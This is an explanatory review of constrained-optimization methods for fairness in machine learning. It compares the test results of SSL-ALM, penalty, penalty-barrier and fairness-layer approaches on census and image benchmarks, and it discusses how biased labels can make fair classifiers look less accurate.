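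The network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons with ReLU activations, and it did not see race. The constraint allowed the two groups' average losses to differ by at most 0.005. Kliachkin and colleagues ran four constrained methods: SSL-ALM, the same method without its smoothing term (ALM), Stochastic Ghost and the switching subgradient method. The baselines were ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a version with a fixed penalty on accuracy differences from the FAIRRET library. These are the test averages over ten runs:

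| | Error | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| FAIRRET penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| ALM | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |

Independence is another name for demographic parity, and separation is another name for equalized odds. Each column after the first shows the average distance between the groups' rates and their common mean, so zero is perfect.

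SSL-ALM cut the separation measure by 30%, from 0.155 to 0.108, and raised the error by 1.4 points. That increase is not much larger than the noise, since each method's error varied by one to two points between runs. On the training data, the error rose by 2.2 points. Some of the accuracy lost there was probably memorisation, which wouldn't have helped on new people.

A lottery that replaced a random 30% of the unconstrained network's predictions with "low" would shrink every rate of positive predictions by 30%, which would also bring the separation measure to 0.108. If at least half of the records belong to white people, the lottery's expected error would be between 22.4% and 23.9%, only slightly worse than SSL-ALM's 22.3%. The lottery would also lower the independence measure to about 0.068, further than SSL-ALM did.

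### Why the other measures moved only indirectly

This comparison is a little unfair to SSL-ALM because its constraint limited the difference in average loss rather than separation, and equal losses don't imply equal decisions. The switching subgradient method shows this most clearly. It met the loss constraint best in training, but its separation measure on the test data was 0.168, worse than with no constraint.

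The constrained network's outputs show how groups can have almost equal losses but receive very unequal decisions. The outputs clustered near the middle of the range, and in the tuning runs the network's loss was about 0.57, compared with 0.41 for unconstrained training. A network that gives everyone a probability close to one half has a loss near 0.69 for everyone, so the groups' losses are almost equal. But most white people could still fall just above the cut-off and most others just below it.

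ALM has a different problem. Its sufficiency measure was 0.057 in training, slightly better than without a constraint, but 0.221 in testing. This figure is an exception to Kliachkin and colleagues' statement that the pattern on the test set resembles the one in training. A developer who cares about a particular criterion should constrain it, or at least measure it on new data.

### How sensitive the penalties were

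For the FAIRRET penalty, Kliachkin and colleagues tried several weights on the Oklahoma validation data. In effect, this traces a trade-off curve:

| Penalty weight | Loss | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

A penalty weight of 1 halves the violation without increasing the loss. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 increases the loss a lot, and at 4 the loss is close to its value before training, about 0.7, so the network has learned almost nothing. SSL-ALM reached a loss of 0.447 with a violation of 0.007. Interpolating linearly between the penalty results for weights 2 and 3 gives a loss of about 0.49 at that violation, so SSL-ALM did better than the penalty there. However, SSL-ALM's violation varied between measurements by more than its average.

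Some of the sensitivity is unavoidable because changing a penalty weight moves the network along the trade-off curve, as changing a tolerance does. SSL-ALM's tolerance stayed fixed throughout tuning, and its loss ranged only from 0.422 to 0.456 across 12 settings. But a constraint doesn't guarantee such stability. With the switching subgradient method, lowering the constraint step size from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the loss from 0.626 to 0.469 but raised the violation from zero to 0.018. Kliachkin and colleagues found no setting at which this method both met the limit and matched the other methods' loss.

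### The census benchmark: Virginia

The second experiment used Virginia records with five marital-status groups. Each group's average loss had to stay within 0.05 of the mean of the five. Over ten runs, unconstrained training broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Training with a fixed penalty on the loss differences met every limit on the training data, but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data. SSL-ALM, Stochastic Ghost and the switching subgradient method stayed within the limits.

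The tuned penalty was still competitive. On the validation data, a weight of 0.4 gave a loss of 0.512 with a largest violation of 0.001. SSL-ALM had essentially no violation, but its loss was between 0.530 and 0.542 at the four settings tried. Unconstrained training had a loss of 0.432. Kliachkin and colleagues call the penalty's performance comparable to that of the constrained methods, but argue against it because finding the right weight takes work. A weight of 0.3 gave a violation of 0.030, and a weight of 0.5 raised the loss to 0.550.

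The paper doesn't report error rates for Virginia, so we don't know how many wrong decisions the constraint adds, if any. A higher loss can mean more errors, but it can also mean that the network makes the same decisions with less confidence.

### The stochastic penalty-barrier method

Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Methods for Constrained Machine Learning*, tested the penalty-barrier method against SSL-ALM and the switching subgradient method. Unless the network is far inside the limit, the method's multiplicative update of λ is

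$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\left(1 + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{v}{p}\right)$$

where $v$ is the batch violation, γ smooths the changes and $p$ sets how strongly λ reacts. With γ = 0.9 and $p = 1$, a violation of 0.1 raises λ by 1%. With $p = 0.1$ it raises λ by 10%. The primal step uses a curved penalty on each violation and the same kind of pull towards earlier weights as SSL-ALM.

Three of the eight tests involved fairness between demographic groups, two on income in Virginia and one on occupation level in the Dutch census. Each cell in the table gives the test loss, then the largest difference between groups. In the two-group row, the second figure is the sum of both groups' distances from the overall value.

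| | No constraint | SSL-ALM | Penalty-barrier | Switching subgradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 groups by sex | 0.42 / 0.225 | 0.42 / 0.145 | 0.43 / 0.111 | 0.43 / 0.112 |
| Income, 6 groups by sex and marital status | 0.42 / 0.369 | 0.51 / 0.109 | 0.52 / 0.109 | 0.57 / 0.107 |
| Occupation, 18 groups by sex and age | 0.41 / 0.595 | 0.48 / 0.134 | 0.47 / 0.183 | 0.63 / 0.070 |

The fairness constraint barely reduces accuracy with two groups, but with six groups in the same data, the loss rises by about 0.1, although the two tests also measure unfairness differently. The paper's labels are inconsistent about whether the income tests limit differences in positive predictions or in accuracy.

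Bosák and colleagues judge their method to be about as good as SSL-ALM on all three tests, and the figures don't contradict that. On the Dutch data, the penalty-barrier method has the lower loss and SSL-ALM the smaller difference between groups, so one point per method can't show which is better. The figures also make the loss look slightly better than it should, because each comes from the epoch with the best *test* loss, which favours epochs when the network happens to meet the constraint less strictly. The results average only three runs, and the Dutch task used batches of at most 72 people, with no more than four from each group.

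The penalty-barrier method's three reported wins are on two physics problems and the earlier image-recognition task with 100 classes, where SSL-ALM learned almost nothing. On the image task, the penalty-barrier method reached a test loss of 3.23, against 4.64 for SSL-ALM, but its largest difference between classes was 1.47, against 0.18. This is a win only if a useful classifier matters more than a fair one, which is a reasonable priority here but is inconsistent with a strict constraint. With the task's 9,900 constraints, an epoch took about three times as long as in unconstrained training.

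### The fairness layer

Troxell and colleagues build the constraint into the network as a fairness layer. The layer makes the smallest change to a batch's raw outputs, in total squared distance, that brings the groups' averages within the tolerance of each other. In the earlier five-person batch, the men averaged 0.6 and the women 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, the layer would lower every man's output by 0.06 and raise every woman's by 0.09, giving averages of 0.54 and 0.49.

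The layer is active during and after training. It blocks the part of each gradient that would only push against the limit, so the network learns predictions that remain useful after the adjustment. The layer requires knowing each person's group at decision time, and a person's result depends on who else is in the batch. The guarantee covers average outputs rather than yes-or-no decisions.

The fairest comparison is with projection, which applies the same adjustment to a network trained without it. Across five image networks, the fairness layer was more accurate every time:

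| | CelebA (smiling) | FairFace (over or under 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 81.4–91.8% | 67.3–80.8% |
| Projection | 80.9–89.3% | 67.0–76.5% |
| Fixed penalties | 50.0–50.1% | 55.0–55.1% |

The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic data sets, depending on the batch sizes. It did worse than the other methods on six to eight of the data sets, when the network's outputs had to stay within a narrow range.

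Troxell and colleagues also report large gains over "Lagrangian" methods, but on the image tasks those baselines are the collapsed fixed-penalty networks described earlier, and none of them learns a multiplier. The tolerances were tiny, at 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace, measured on the raw outputs before they become probabilities. Results at this extreme of the trade-off curve are little evidence of how a learned multiplier would do at a tolerance of 5 points.

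The image results also include no unconstrained network, so they don't show how much the fairness limits reduced accuracy. A smaller test on 1,200 employees' wages comes closer to measuring this. The layer met all ten limits with a mean squared error of 0.0834. A penalty too weak to meet more than one of them had an error of 0.0827, so meeting the other nine raised the error by less than 1%.

### When the cost is only apparent

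All these costs use the recorded labels as the standard of accuracy. If the labels are biased, a fair classifier can look less accurate while making better predictions. Rychener and colleagues construct an example with two groups of equal size. Half the people in each group have a strong record and half a weak one. The true outcome depends only on the record, but the recorded label understates people with strong records in group B:

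| | Truly positive | Recorded as positive | Best prediction for recorded labels | Prediction under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong record | 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Group A, weak record | 30% | 30% | No | No |
| Group B, strong record | 70% | 40% | No | Yes |
| Group B, weak record | 30% | 40% | No | No |

Without a constraint, the best classifier for the recorded labels rejects everyone in group B. Its error on those labels is the average of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0.35. Under exact parity, the classifier in the last column accepts people with strong records in both groups. This raises the error on the recorded labels from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowers the error on the true outcomes from 0.40 to 0.30. A developer who could see only the recorded labels would wrongly conclude that the constraint had made the classifier less accurate.

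Parity constrains only how many people are accepted from each group, so it doesn't guarantee this gain even in the example. A classifier that accepts group B's weak records and rejects its strong ones also satisfies parity and also has an error of 0.40 on the recorded labels, but its error on the true outcomes is 0.50. Rychener and colleagues present the better classifier as the optimum, but the two can't be distinguished using the recorded labels, which show the same 40% for both kinds of record in group B.

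Hiding the group from the classifier would settle which rule to use here. Across both groups, 55% of people with strong records and 35% of those with weak records have a positive label, so the most accurate single rule is to accept only people with strong records. This works because the record is independent of the group, which is rarely true of real data.

The argument for parity also depends on knowledge from outside the data. Rychener and colleagues prove that if the chance of a positive outcome, given a person's features, has the same distribution in both groups, then at least one of the most accurate classifiers already satisfies parity. In that case, imposing parity on a classifier trained on biased labels restores a property of the ideal classifier. But the developer has no true labels to check this assumption against, and Rychener and colleagues stress that fairness constraints don't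 always improve accuracy on the true target.

Another of their examples shows the opposite outcome. An employer sets salaries by predicted skill. Younger candidates' skill equals their college grade, while older candidates' skill equals their work experience, which the employer can't observe. Grades and experience are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most accurate rule uses the grade for younger candidates and predicts 0.5 for every older one. This violates parity because only younger candidates' predictions vary.

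Exact parity requires the same spread of predictions in both groups. If the groups are equally large, the best fair rule moves younger people's predictions halfway towards 0.5 and gives older people predictions based on their grades. The mean squared error rises from 0.042 to 0.0625, and older candidates' salaries now depend on grades that have nothing to do with their skill.
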